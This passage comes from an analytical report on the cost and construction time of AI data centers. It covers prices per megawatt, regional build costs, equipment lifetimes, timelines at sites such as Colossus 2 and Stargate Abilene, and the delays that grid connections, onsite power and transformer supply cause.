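| Facility | IT power | $12 million |
| Facility, servers and network | Facility power | $29 million |
| Facility, servers and network | IT power | $38 million |
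| Facility, servers and network | Server power | $43 million |
| Facility, servers, network and onsite power plant | IT power | $41–46 million |

Including the servers roughly triples the price, a much larger change than either of the other choices makes. These prices exclude any power plant that a utility builds to serve the site, because the data center pays for it through its electricity bill.

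The $10 to 15 million per megawatt that Patel gave the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 is a year's rent for compute. It is easy to mistake for a construction cost because it is close to the cost of a facility.

Sale prices differ from construction costs too, because a buyer usually pays for the land and the developer's profit as well. MSCI, a financial data company, found that $10 to 15 million per megawatt was the most common price band in American data-center deals in 2025, accounting for nearly 35% of transactions. In the largest deal, the investment firm Blue Owl took an 80% stake in Meta's Hyperion campus at a price that implied just over $15 million per megawatt.

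Newer hardware also raises the total. Foxconn, a large manufacturer of AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. It would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or about $32 billion in total, which leaves about $15 billion for the facility and any other equipment. The gigawatt could refer to IT power or facility power. If it is facility power, the total, rack and remaining costs per gigawatt of IT power are each about 1.3 times as high.

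The next table restates five estimates on the same basis, in millions of dollars per megawatt of IT power. An asterisk marks an amount taken from Epoch's current estimate because the original estimate does not cover that part of the cost.

| Estimate | As published | Servers and network | Facility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion per GW of server power | 26.3 | 12.3 | 38.6 |
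| Epoch AI, late 2026 | $38 billion per GW of IT power | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Turner & Townsend, Columbus, liquid-cooled | $9.8 per watt plus 7–10% | 26* | 10.5–10.8 | 36.5–36.8 |
| Foxconn, reported by Wccftech | Up to $47 billion per GW | 32–42 | 15–19 | 47–61 |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026 | $40–50 billion per GW of critical IT | 40–50 | 12* | 52–62 |

Estimates of facility costs are fairly close, and differ mostly on the cost of the servers. Patel said that the $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt that people quote for AI is "really just the critical IT", meaning the servers and network, and that the buildings and power plants cost extra. Epoch puts the same equipment at only $26 billion, even though its breakdown relies on estimates from Patel's firm.

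The most likely explanation is that the two figures are for different generations of hardware. Epoch's model uses the price of GB200 racks. If Foxconn's gigawatt refers to facility power, its price for Vera Rubin racks comes to about $42 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is within Patel's range.

Patel's totals for 2026 are inconsistent with a price of $40 to 50 billion per gigawatt for servers and network. At that price, the 30 GW he expected the world to add would cost $1.2 to 1.5 trillion, but he put all capital expenditure for the year at a little over $1 trillion. For 2028 he gave more than $2.5 trillion of IT spending and roughly 70 GW, or at least $36 billion per gigawatt. Epoch's figure therefore fits data centers opened through 2026 better, while $40 billion or more per gigawatt is plausible for the servers in later ones.

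### Costs by region

Turner & Townsend's 2025 index compares what a standard air-cooled data center of 30 to 50 MW would cost in different cities. The table shows a selection of these cities. The Kuala Lumpur and Shanghai figures come from Ngo (2025), *Singapore ranked world's 2nd-most expensive market for data center construction*.

| City | Facility cost per MW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Tokyo | $15.2 million |
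| Singapore | $14.5 million |
| Zurich | $14.2 million |
| Silicon Valley | $13.3 million |
| Oslo | $12.4 million |
| Kuala Lumpur | $11.4 million |
| Paris, Amsterdam | $10.8 million |
| Madrid, Dublin | $10.0 million |
| Phoenix, Columbus | $9.8 million |
| Charlotte | $9.5 million |
| Shanghai | $6.1 million |

Cushman & Wakefield reports similar costs in Asia. According to TechNode Global, its 2026 guide puts mid-range costs per megawatt at $16 million in Japan, $14.4 million in Singapore and $7.1 million in mainland China. Costs also vary within a country. The guide's range for mainland China is $5.6 million to $8.6 million, and in the United States, building in Silicon Valley costs 40% more than in Charlotte.

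Turner & Townsend attributes the high costs in Tokyo, Singapore and Zurich to scarce land, few contractors and local labor conditions. The index excludes land purchases, so the full cost difference between these cities and cheaper ones is probably larger. Costs are also higher where builders have little experience. Lagos entered the 2024 index as the seventh most expensive market because builders had to set up new supply chains there. A year later, with the supply chains in place, it ranked 27th, at $10.5 million per megawatt.

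The Middle East was the cheapest region in the 2026 index, averaging $9.93 million per megawatt, according to CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026). That is only slightly more than Columbus cost a year earlier, so the cheaper American markets had little disadvantage in construction cost.

Location affects the total cost much less once the servers are included. A facility in Tokyo costs 55% more than one in Columbus, but adding $26 million of servers and network equipment per megawatt to each reduces the difference to 15%.

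China is an exception because export controls limit which chips its data-center operators can buy. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America* estimates that a 400 MW facility would cost $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, or $6 million and $10 million per megawatt. But Chinese chips deliver less computing per watt. Patel roughly estimates that in 2029, 50 GW of mostly Chinese chips would be worth as much as 20 GW of American ones. At that ratio, a Chinese operator would need 2.5 MW to match one American megawatt, and the buildings would cost $15 million, compared with $10 million in the United States.

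### Which way costs are moving

Construction costs have risen every year since at least 2022. Turner & Townsend's index rose 15% in 2022 (Digitalisation World, *Data centres feel the crunch of escalating costs and labour race*), 6% in 2023 (Alsop, 2023, *Data centre sector eyes key emerging markets to deliver on soaring demand*), 9% in 2024 and 5.5% in 2025. These increases compound to about 40% over four years, although the index covered more cities each time. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a brokerage newsletter and a weaker source, gives a similar rise, from $7.7 million per megawatt in 2020 to $11.3 million in 2026.

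American construction costs rose 13% in 2026, more than twice the global rate and about three times the average of the past decade, according to International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026). Turner & Townsend had expected a modest increase. Epoch published its cost model before this index came out. If the whole facility cost also rose 13%, Epoch's $12 million would become $13.6 million, and the cost including servers would rise by about 4%.

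Builders have reported steeper increases than the index. In Turner & Townsend's 2025 survey, 47% of respondents said that contractors' bids had risen by 6 to 15% in a year, and another 21% reported increases of more than 15%. This may be partly because the index tracks a standard air-cooled building, while respondents described their own projects, some of which were larger and liquid-cooled.

Several changes in design and supply affect the cost, and the evidence for them is uneven:

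| Change | Effect on facility cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid cooling for denser racks | 7–10% higher | Measured on American projects of similar capacity |
| Scarce equipment and labor, tight schedules | Higher | Included in the 13% rise, but not measured separately |
| Onsite power | $2.5–7.7 million per MW higher | Calculated from generator prices and the need for spares |
| Less backup equipment | Lower | Turner & Townsend describes it without giving a figure |
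| Larger campuses | Lower | Turner & Townsend describes economies of scale without giving a figure |
| Prefabrication | Probably lower where site labor is expensive | No separate figure from Turner & Townsend or Epoch |

Liquid cooling explains only a small part of the rise. Even if every American data center had switched from air to liquid cooling in a single year, costs would have risen 7 to 10%, less than the 13% rise in 2026. The index also tracks roughly the same type of building, so most of that 13% should reflect higher prices for the same work. Paul Barry, who leads Turner & Townsend's North American data-center business, says contractors have also begun to add financial protection to their bids.

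AI data centers can save money by accepting lower reliability. Cloud customers expect no interruptions, so cloud data centers have duplicate power equipment and full backup. An operator that trains models can often tolerate an outage and may leave out some of this equipment. Electrical equipment is about half the facility cost, so the saving could be considerable. Builders can also use prefabrication, which moves assembly from the site to a factory and reduces the need for scarce electricians and pipefitters. Its main benefit may be speed, so a builder might choose it even if it saved no money.

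Server prices may be changing more than construction prices. Epoch AI found that the cost of AI chips per watt had been nearly flat, but Foxconn's racks cost at least 25% more per gigawatt than the servers and network in Epoch's model. Memory is one likely cause. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, grew from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% by 2026, according to Epoch. Patel said memory makers were raising prices very quickly.

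### Lifetimes and yearly cost

The parts of a data center wear out or become obsolete at different rates. Patel puts the life of a data center building at 15 to 20 years and that of a power plant at 30, while accountants usually write off servers over about five or six. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names frequent hardware upgrades as one reason AI data centers are expensive to own. If chips last five years, a building that stands for 15 will house three generations of them. At $26 million per megawatt for each generation, the hardware costs $78 million per megawatt over that period, compared with $12 million for the building.

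To compare the two parts fairly, Epoch AI converts each into a yearly cost. It multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, the equal yearly payment that would repay one dollar with interest over the life of the asset:

Capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n the lifetime in years. Epoch's factors are 0.24 for servers and network and 0.13 for the facility. At a cost of capital of 9%, for example, these correspond to lifetimes of about 5.5 and 14 years. For a data center with 1 GW of IT power, the result is:

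| Part | Purchase price | Factor | Yearly cost | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | $26 billion | 0.24 | $6.2 billion | 72% |
| Facility | $12 billion | 0.13 | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Operation | – | – | $0.9 billion | 10% |
| Total | $38 billion | – | $8.7 billion | 100% |

Epoch's own total is $8.5 billion. The small difference comes from rounding and from land, which Epoch treats separately because it does not wear out. The facility is almost a third of the purchase price but less than a fifth of the yearly cost.

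Electricity is the largest operating expense. Epoch estimates it at about $0.6 billion a year, assuming a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use at 71% of capacity and an average PUE of 1.14. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a figure of $1.3 billion from the analyst Stacy Rasgon, which uses a price of 15 cents and equals the cost of running 1 GW at full power all year. Using Rasgon's figure would raise the yearly total by about 8%, so even a large error in the power bill matters less than the price of the servers.

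The yearly cost depends most on how long the IT equipment lasts. Epoch's estimate of $8.5 billion a year would rise to about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. Doubling the price of the facility would add only $1.6 billion. Foxconn's figures imply a fairly short life of about four years, since they put yearly depreciation at six times the $1.3 billion power bill, or about $7.8 billion, on $32 billion of racks.

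The facility's share of the total stays small only if the building remains useful for later chips. If the next generation needed a new facility, the owner would have to recover the $12 billion over the life of one set of servers. At a factor of 0.24, that would cost $2.9 billion a year, or 29% of a $10 billion total. JLL's *Building data centers beyond the first term lease* (2026) argues that today's design choices will determine whether buildings can adapt to future hardware, cooling and energy needs. A full rebuild is unlikely, because the land, the grid connection and much of the electrical plant can stay. But Foxconn's 3,557 racks would average 281 kW each if they shared a full gigawatt, more than twice the 120 kW of a GB200 rack. Even at three-quarters of that average, each rack would need much more cooling than a hall built for GB200 systems provides.

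Servers cost more than the facility that houses them, and an unfinished facility can leave all of them idle. Once the owner has bought servers for a 1 GW site, each month of delay wastes about $520 million of their useful life, so opening ten weeks earlier would offset a 10% cost overrun on the facility.

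## How long construction takes, stage by stage

Building a data hall takes roughly 13 to 18 months from bare ground to running chips. Getting a power connection and large electrical equipment often takes longer. More than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026).

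### From land to the first workload

The table follows a single building of about 100 MW. Many stages overlap, so the total is shorter than the sum of the durations.

| Stage | Work | Typical time | Runs alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site control | Check power and fiber, then buy, lease or reserve land | 3–6 months, sometimes over a year | Request for power |
| Power agreement | Utility studies the load and builds a connection, or developer arranges onsite generation | 2–7 years on a busy grid, under a year with rented turbines | Every stage before commissioning |
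| Design | Engineers draw up the building and its systems | 6–12 months | Permits, equipment orders |
| Permits | Authorities approve buildings and generators | Days to 8 months or more | Design, equipment orders |
| Equipment orders | Factories make transformers, switchgear and chillers | 1–3 years | Design, permits, clearing, shell |
| Ground clearing | Crews level the site and lay foundations | 2–4 months | Equipment manufacture |
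| Shell | Crews put up frame, walls and roof | About 6 months | Equipment manufacture |
| Electrical and cooling installation, commissioning | Crews connect the equipment and test it under load | 5–8 months | Rack delivery |
| Racks and first workload | Technicians install and network the servers, then run the first jobs | About 3 months | End of installation |

The planning and design times come from Giga Energy, a power-equipment supplier that allows 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. LVI Associates (2025), a recruitment firm, estimates that the first checks of power, grid capacity and fiber take two to six months. These are rules of thumb, and large sites can take longer. According to WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, a weak source, Amazon was choosing the New Carlisle site in late 2022, more than a year before crews cleared any land.

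A developer can control a site without owning it, through a purchase agreement, a long lease or an exclusivity agreement. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of three things: land, a defined power supply and permits.

Permit times vary widely. Texas approved a 360 MW power plant for Stargate Abilene six days after the application, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. In New Mexico, regulators extended their planned review of two gas plants for another Stargate campus to eight months, and Oracle withdrew the applications after just over five months.

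The stages on the ground are easier to time because they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to the end of May 2024, and Cleanview dates the first vertical construction to September. Work on Building 4 began in March 2025, its roof was complete by late September, and the building probably opened in May 2026. Racks can arrive while other crews are still working. Oracle began delivering them to Building 1 in June 2025, three months before the whole building was running.

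Clearing, shell construction and installation must happen in sequence, and together take the 13 to 18 months given above. Getting the equipment takes longer. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, reports that the IEA puts the wait for a transformer at two to three years. Installation and testing add another 5 to 8 months, for a total of 29 to 44 months. A grid connection can take longer still. In Northern Virginia, the wait has grown from two years to as much as seven, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas.

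The longest sequence of dependent steps usually runs from the request for power, through the finished connection, to commissioning. On a site that already has power, the longest sequence includes the wait for transformers. A developer who spends six months securing land, then orders transformers and waits three years for them, and then needs eight months for installation will take 50 months in total.

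Developers can shorten the schedule by ordering equipment early. Transformers need to be on site when electrical installation begins, about nine months after clearing starts, so a developer facing a two- to three-year wait has to order them 15 to 27 months before clearing. Hyperscalers now commonly reserve transformers and switchgear while still defining the project, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. A newcomer without the money for deposits can't easily do the same.

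### Why published build times differ

Published times start and stop at different events. Epoch's range of 1 to 3.6 years, for example, leaves out everything before construction and runs until a campus has 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI uses three milestones:

- **Construction kickoff** is the start of visible land clearing or construction, which Epoch checks against satellite images or local permits.
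- **First operational** is the first sign of electrical load or operation. Epoch infers it from documents, or from images of a finished building with power and cooling equipment.
- **1 GW threshold** is the earliest date on which total facility power reaches 1 GW. The campus may still be far from complete.

Satellite images can't show whether chips are running inside a building, so Epoch has to estimate the second milestone, first operation. By default, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, racks and networking. If power or cooling equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits for evidence of both.

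The exception mattered for Abilene's Building 4, whose roof was complete by 26 September 2025. The default would have put its opening in late February 2026, but in mid-January it had only about 80% of its chillers. On 22 April Oracle reported 200 MW in operation at the site, which matches the capacity of the first two buildings alone. Epoch AI settled on 23 May as the opening date, eight months after it saw the finished roof. For later buildings at the Shackelford campus in Texas, Epoch AI takes the construction completion dates in the permits and adds six months for installation and commissioning.

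The dates have other weaknesses. Detailed satellite images are sporadic, so a campus that crosses 1 GW between two updates may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch records the crossing. Some companies also call a site "operational" when it draws power, and others when its computing cluster is online.

Published build times for Colossus 2 in Memphis vary. SpaceX's share-offering prospectus, the *S-1/A*, gives 91 days for the first cluster of about 110,000 GPUs. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) gives about six months from the purchase of the warehouse to 200 MW of installed cooling. The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* give almost eight months to the first working cluster.

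| Start | End | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | First cluster online | 91 days | SpaceX |
| Warehouse purchase, 7 March 2025 | Chillers for 200 MW on site, 22 August 2025 | 168 days | Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Land clearing, 28 February 2025 | First cluster online, 19 October 2025 | 233 days | Epoch AI |
| Land clearing, 28 February 2025 | More than 1 GW of facility power, 15 June 2026 | 472 days | Calculated from Epoch AI |

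SpaceX may have counted its 91 days from the arrival of the racks. Counting back 91 days from Epoch's opening date gives 20 July, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, showed racks in the building that month. SpaceX also reports that the second cluster took 64 days, while Epoch's dates for the two clusters are 169 days apart. The 91-day and 64-day figures probably measure how fast the company can install computers in a building that is nearly ready.

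SpaceX compares its 91 days with an industry benchmark of two years for a new 100 MW data center on undeveloped land. The benchmark includes time to build the shell, which Colossus 2 already had.

Estimates of build time also depend on which projects are counted. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite monitoring to follow 138 American projects, with a combined capacity of 9 GW, that were scheduled to open in 2025. SynMax, which sells this monitoring, found that the median build was about five months shorter than its earlier baseline and that large sites took no longer than small ones. But large campuses made up 94% of the sample, so there were few small sites to compare them with. The median also leaves out projects that never broke ground and the most extreme cases.

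The software company OpenSpace says hyperscale data centers take 12 to 24 months to build, and corporate and rental ones take 12 to 18 months. A hyperscale campus contains many buildings, but if crews work on them in parallel, it need not take longer than a corporate or rental data center to open its first hall.

Epoch's range of 1 to 3.6 years, published in November 2025, included projections. The one-year minimum came from xAI's plan for Colossus 2, which actually took more than 15 months by the dates above. More campuses have passed 1 GW since the range was published, so it is now possible to compare how they did it.

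### What made the fastest projects fast

The next table applies Epoch's milestones to four well-documented sites. The times to 1 GW are calculated from Epoch's estimates of IT power and its ratios of facility power to IT power.

| Site | Construction kickoff | To first operation | To 1 GW of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | 3.6 months | Not reached |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 7.7 months | 15.5 months |
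| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16.5 months | 25.5 months |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months | 29 months |

**Colossus 1** opened quickly because xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, which saved most of the clearing and building work (8 to 10 months in the first table). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site, and reports 100,000 H100s running on 2 September, 131 days later. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives a build time of 122 days and says others had told the company to expect 24 months.

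Grid power did not hold the project back either. Rented gas turbines supplied much of the power, and 200,000 GPUs were already running in March 2025, when a second substation was still not fully connected. A third substation had followed by February 2026. xAI's headline figures are 122 days for the original build and 92 days to double the cluster, or 214 days in total. Its own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 GPUs, about two months longer.

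**Colossus 2** repeated the method on a larger scale. xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse and avoided a long wait for power by putting turbines at a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, Mississippi allowed the company to run them for up to 12 months without a permit. xAI rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which already owned a fleet, so it didn't have to wait for new ones. Batteries and power lines connected the two sites.

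By Epoch's dates, the first cluster at Colossus 2 opened in half the time Abilene needed. Ontiveros and colleagues report a larger gap, with 6 months for Colossus 2 and 15 for Abilene, but they count the 6 months only until the chillers were in place, about two months before the cluster came online.

Amazon built its New Carlisle data center from scratch and ran it on grid power. It cleared the land in February 2024 and repeated a standard building design, so crews could work on many similar buildings at once. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power were operational by June 2025. The site cools its chips with air, without the usual rows of external chillers, which probably shortened installation.

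DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a much shorter time, seven months from a construction start in September 2024, but Epoch saw land being cleared seven months before that. Epoch's June opening date is also an estimate, based on the roofs having been complete for more than five months. Amazon's cloud chief confirmed in October that about 500,000 chips were running, which fits the seven buildings.

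**Stargate Abilene** also started from bare land. The developer, Crusoe, had thousands of people working around the clock and finished the first two buildings about 12 months after vertical construction began, the fastest time Cleanview has measured. The site already had a substation from 2022, expanded in 2024, that could supply both buildings, according to Epoch AI. The onsite power plant was only half installed when Building 1 opened.

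The early speed did not last. The Information, as cited by Cleanview, reported that power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. Crusoe had planned to finish Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2026, a year after starting them. Epoch estimates that they opened in May, but Cleanview reported in June that they were still not online. Oracle confirmed in September that its customer had received six buildings, so Buildings 3 and 4 took between 14 and 18 months to complete.

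Meta found another way to avoid waiting for a shell, putting GPU clusters in climate-controlled tents while the concrete walls of the permanent buildings were still curing. At one site the first tents appeared eight weeks after land clearing began, and the site opened faster than any other in SynMax's sample. The tents seem to explain that record better than any general advantage Meta has as a builder, because its 11 projects took longer overall than the industry average.

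### Two delays, in New Jersey and Texas

A builder can also shorten the shell stage and still finish late, as the developer DataOne did in New Jersey, where it is building a 300 MW campus for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned to deliver the first 50 MW building in four months using precast concrete and factory-assembled parts. Its published targets were 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

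Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from company statements and satellite images:

| Date | Company's position | Progress on site |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First delivery moves to August | Not reported |
| September 2025 | Full 50 MW building is almost ready, after six months instead of four | Chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | – | First 25 MW delivered |
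| Mid-December 2025 | – | Second set of chillers still incomplete |
| January or February 2026 | – | Full 50 MW complete, by the analysts' estimate |

The building took 10 to 11 months, which the analysts consider very fast by industry standards but was longer than planned. An executive on the project attributed two months of the delay to late equipment. Most of the rest came from electrical and cooling installation and from commissioning, which took far longer than the shell. Prefabrication saved time, but on a part of the job that was already quick. At the end of 2025 the campus had about 25 MW running, a quarter of what DataOne had promised.

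The delay at Denton, Texas, began at an earlier stage. Core Scientific, a bitcoin-mining company converting sites to AI use, had agreed to supply the cloud company CoreWeave. It said in its third-quarter 2024 results that it planned to begin deliveries across its CoreWeave sites, including Denton, by the end of June 2025.

A quarter later, Core Scientific added 70 MW to the Denton plan and reported permit problems, which it said it had resolved with CoreWeave. It also had to change the building's systems because of design problems with Nvidia's GB200 servers. It now aimed to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. In its second-quarter 2025 report, the company mentioned further delays from weather and construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploding transformer contributed to these delays.

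A satellite image from 29 October 2025 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. With two months left to reach the 250 MW target, the analysts concluded that Core Scientific would miss it. Permits and redesign had fallen behind first, and now cooling installation was late too. The public record shows how many months each cause added in the New Jersey case but not in Denton, so it is hard to tell how much of the Denton delay an experienced builder could have avoided.

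In both cases, the opening date was easier to predict from progress on the chillers than from progress on the walls. A building with a finished roof but no cooling is still months from running its first workload.

### How a campus adds compute in steps

Large campuses open one building or group of buildings at a time. At Abilene, each of the eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power:

| Date | Buildings open | IT power |
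|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW |

Several of these dates are estimates. Oracle gave no opening date for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI inferred one from how long Building 3 took to go from a similar state to operation. If the dates are right, the campus will have 824 MW at the end of 2026 but will average only about 430 MW over the year. Multiplying the year-end capacity by 12 months would overstate the campus's compute for 2026 by more than 90%.

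Capacity can arrive at uneven intervals. New Carlisle added capacity four times between June 2025 and October 2026, but Epoch AI expects the next 888 MW only in March 2028, 17 months later. Epoch assumes the new buildings will take 22 months from when their foundations become visible, as Buildings 1 to 16 did. Its notes conflict on whether the new foundations were visible in May 2026 or still absent in early June, so the projected date may be too early.

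Capacity can also fall temporarily. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 340 MW to 268 MW in September 2025, when xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers, and raised it again in November.

To see why the timing of each step matters, suppose a campus has four 100 MW buildings, due to open on 1 January, 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. A megawatt-year is one megawatt of IT capacity available for a full year.

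| Schedule | Capacity at year's end | Available over the year | Available over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 400 MW | 250 MW-years | 400 MW-years |
| First building six months late | 400 MW | 200 MW-years | 400 MW-years |
| Last two buildings six months late | 200 MW | 175 MW-years | 375 MW-years |
| All four buildings six months late | 200 MW | 75 MW-years | 375 MW-years |

If every building is six months late, year-end capacity falls by half, to 200 MW, and the compute available during the year falls by 70%. If only the last two are late, year-end capacity is also 200 MW, but the campus provides more than twice as much compute over the year as when all are late. If only the first is late, year-end capacity is unchanged, but the year's compute falls by a fifth.

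The campus is at full size by the end of the second year in every case, but a six-month delay to all 400 MW still loses 200 megawatt-years, equivalent to 242,000 H100e running for a year if the halls hold GB200 servers. Newer chips could make up part of the loss if the owner has not yet bought the servers. If compute per watt improves by 35% a year, chips half a year newer would provide about 16% more compute in the same halls, and the campus would need roughly three years at full capacity to catch up.

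## Power, equipment, labour and permits: what holds construction up

Crews can build a data hall in little more than a year, so the longest delays usually start outside the building site. A hall can't open until it has a power supply, electrical equipment, skilled installers and official permission.

### Grid connections

A developer who wants grid power applies to the utility or grid operator, which checks whether nearby lines and substations can carry the extra load. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual test, in which the operator subtracts the power it has already promised to others from the most the equipment can carry without overheating, then compares the remainder with the site's greatest demand at the annual peak. If the remainder is too small, the operator has to reinforce the network first. That may mean a larger substation or a new transmission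 line, which takes four to eight years.

Applicants for grid connections also delay one another. Most grid operators used to handle requests in order of arrival, so developers applied early, often in several places, for projects they might never build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites industry insiders who say that developers drop two-thirds of data-center requests when they have to pay. Britain, Germany and Texas now give priority to projects that are ready to build.

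| Region | Planning to connection, Song and colleagues | Time in the queue, Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam / Netherlands | 10 years | Up to 10 years |
| Tokyo / Kanto | 10 years | More than 5 years |
| Frankfurt / Germany | 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| Northern Virginia | 7 years | Up to 7 years |
| London / United Kingdom | 7 years | 5–7 years |
| Atlanta | 5 years | – |
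| Spain | – | 3–5 years |
| California | – | 3 years |
| Dallas | 2.5 years | – |
| Mumbai | 2 years | – |
| United States overall | – | 1–3 years |

The two lists mostly agree but differ on Tokyo, possibly because one counts planning time and the other counts only the queue. Waits also vary widely within the United States, so a developer who can build in Dallas instead of Virginia waits over four years less.

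Some grid operators have stopped taking applications for connections. Song and colleagues list Alberta, Denmark and the Netherlands, where housing, hospitals and schools now get priority. Since December 2025, Ireland has required larger data centers to provide their own power generation, on site or nearby. If regions rely only on expanding their own energy systems, 10 to 15% of the world's data centers will still be waiting for a connection in 2030, according to *Moving bits instead of watts*.

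New transmission lines are unlikely to shorten the queues soon. The United States built an average of 700 miles of them a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year from 2012 to 2016.

### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

Grid operators plan for the highest demand of the year, so most of the time their networks have capacity to spare. A flexible (or non-firm) connection uses this spare capacity by letting a site connect before grid upgrades are finished. In return, the operator may cut the site's load in the few hours when the network is full. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the eastern United States, published a plan of this kind for large loads in January 2026.

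The potential is large in theory. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that the United States and the European Union could take on about 110 GW of new data centers if those centers reduced their grid demand just 1% of the time.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, modeled data centers that can adjust when and where they run their computing. They placed three data centers on a modified version of a standard test network with 118 connection points and simulated every hour of a year. Their model first finds the largest data centers the network can host without new lines. With those sizes fixed, it schedules the computing and the power plants to minimize the cost of generation and carbon. Batch jobs can wait and some interactive requests can move to another site, but all the work must be completed.

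| Flexibility allowed | Change in capacity the network can host |
|---|---|
| None | 4,635 MW (baseline) |
| Moving requests between sites | +5.4% |
| Delaying batch jobs | +21.3% |
| Both | +34.4%, to 6,232 MW |

The combined gain is 362 MW more than the sum of the two separate gains. These percentages apply to one test network and one mix of work, so they can't be applied to Virginia or Texas. A site that mostly answers users' questions has less work to postpone than one that trains models. A site also can't move its requests unless it has a sister site on a less crowded part of the grid.

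A site that shuts down completely for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, loses 1% of its annual rent. A hundred years of such cuts would cost as much rent as waiting one year for a firm connection. Batteries or backup generators could cover many of those hours and reduce the loss further. It is harder to get the grid operator to offer a contract that allows such cuts, since many operators still assess every new load as if it would run at full power during the annual peak.

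### Power plants on site

A developer can also avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, as xAI did in Memphis. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the two approaches using 20 American sites from Epoch's database. Sites that relied mainly on their own power took an average of 13 months from the start to the first working phase, while grid-powered sites took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months for their own model, because Epoch's sample may favor fast projects and grid queues have grown since the earliest sites opened.

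Onsite power saves about a year only if developers can get the generators. Buying the equipment takes one to two years in the United States, and longer for the largest turbines, so a developer who avoids the wait for a grid connection may have to wait for turbines instead. The IEA tracked American data-center projects with onsite gas plants using satellite images and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. It expects onsite gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that this route is faster when it is widely used.

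AI computing is also difficult for a small power plant to supply, because server demand can swing by more than half of rated capacity within a second. A large grid absorbs these swings more easily than onsite turbines do, so sites with their own plants need batteries as well as spare generators. Most operators using onsite gas plan to switch to the grid later, because grid power is usually cheaper.

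### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Both routes need heavy electrical equipment. A missing transformer can hold up a finished building, because crews can't energize or test anything it feeds.

| Equipment | Wait reported in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | More than 2 years on average in North America, up to 5 | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Tap-changer bushings for large transformers | 3–5 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
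| Main product lines at GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric | 3–4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Most other critical equipment | More than 1 year | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Gas turbines of about 50 MW or more | 2–3 years or longer | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Gas turbines, range across models | 4–7 years | *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* |

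Tap changers adjust a transformer's voltage, and bushings are its insulated terminals. Both are small parts, but the factory can't ship the transformer without them. The two ranges for turbines differ partly because they cover different models and delivery slots. Small turbines arrive sooner, though their supply is tightening too.

Before the pandemic, a large transformer took about a year to arrive. Sources disagree on whether equipment supply is still tightening. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of transformers and gas turbines tightened over the past year, while Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that equipment waits had stabilized somewhat. Even if waits have stopped growing, they could still be too long for a building that takes 18 months to construct.

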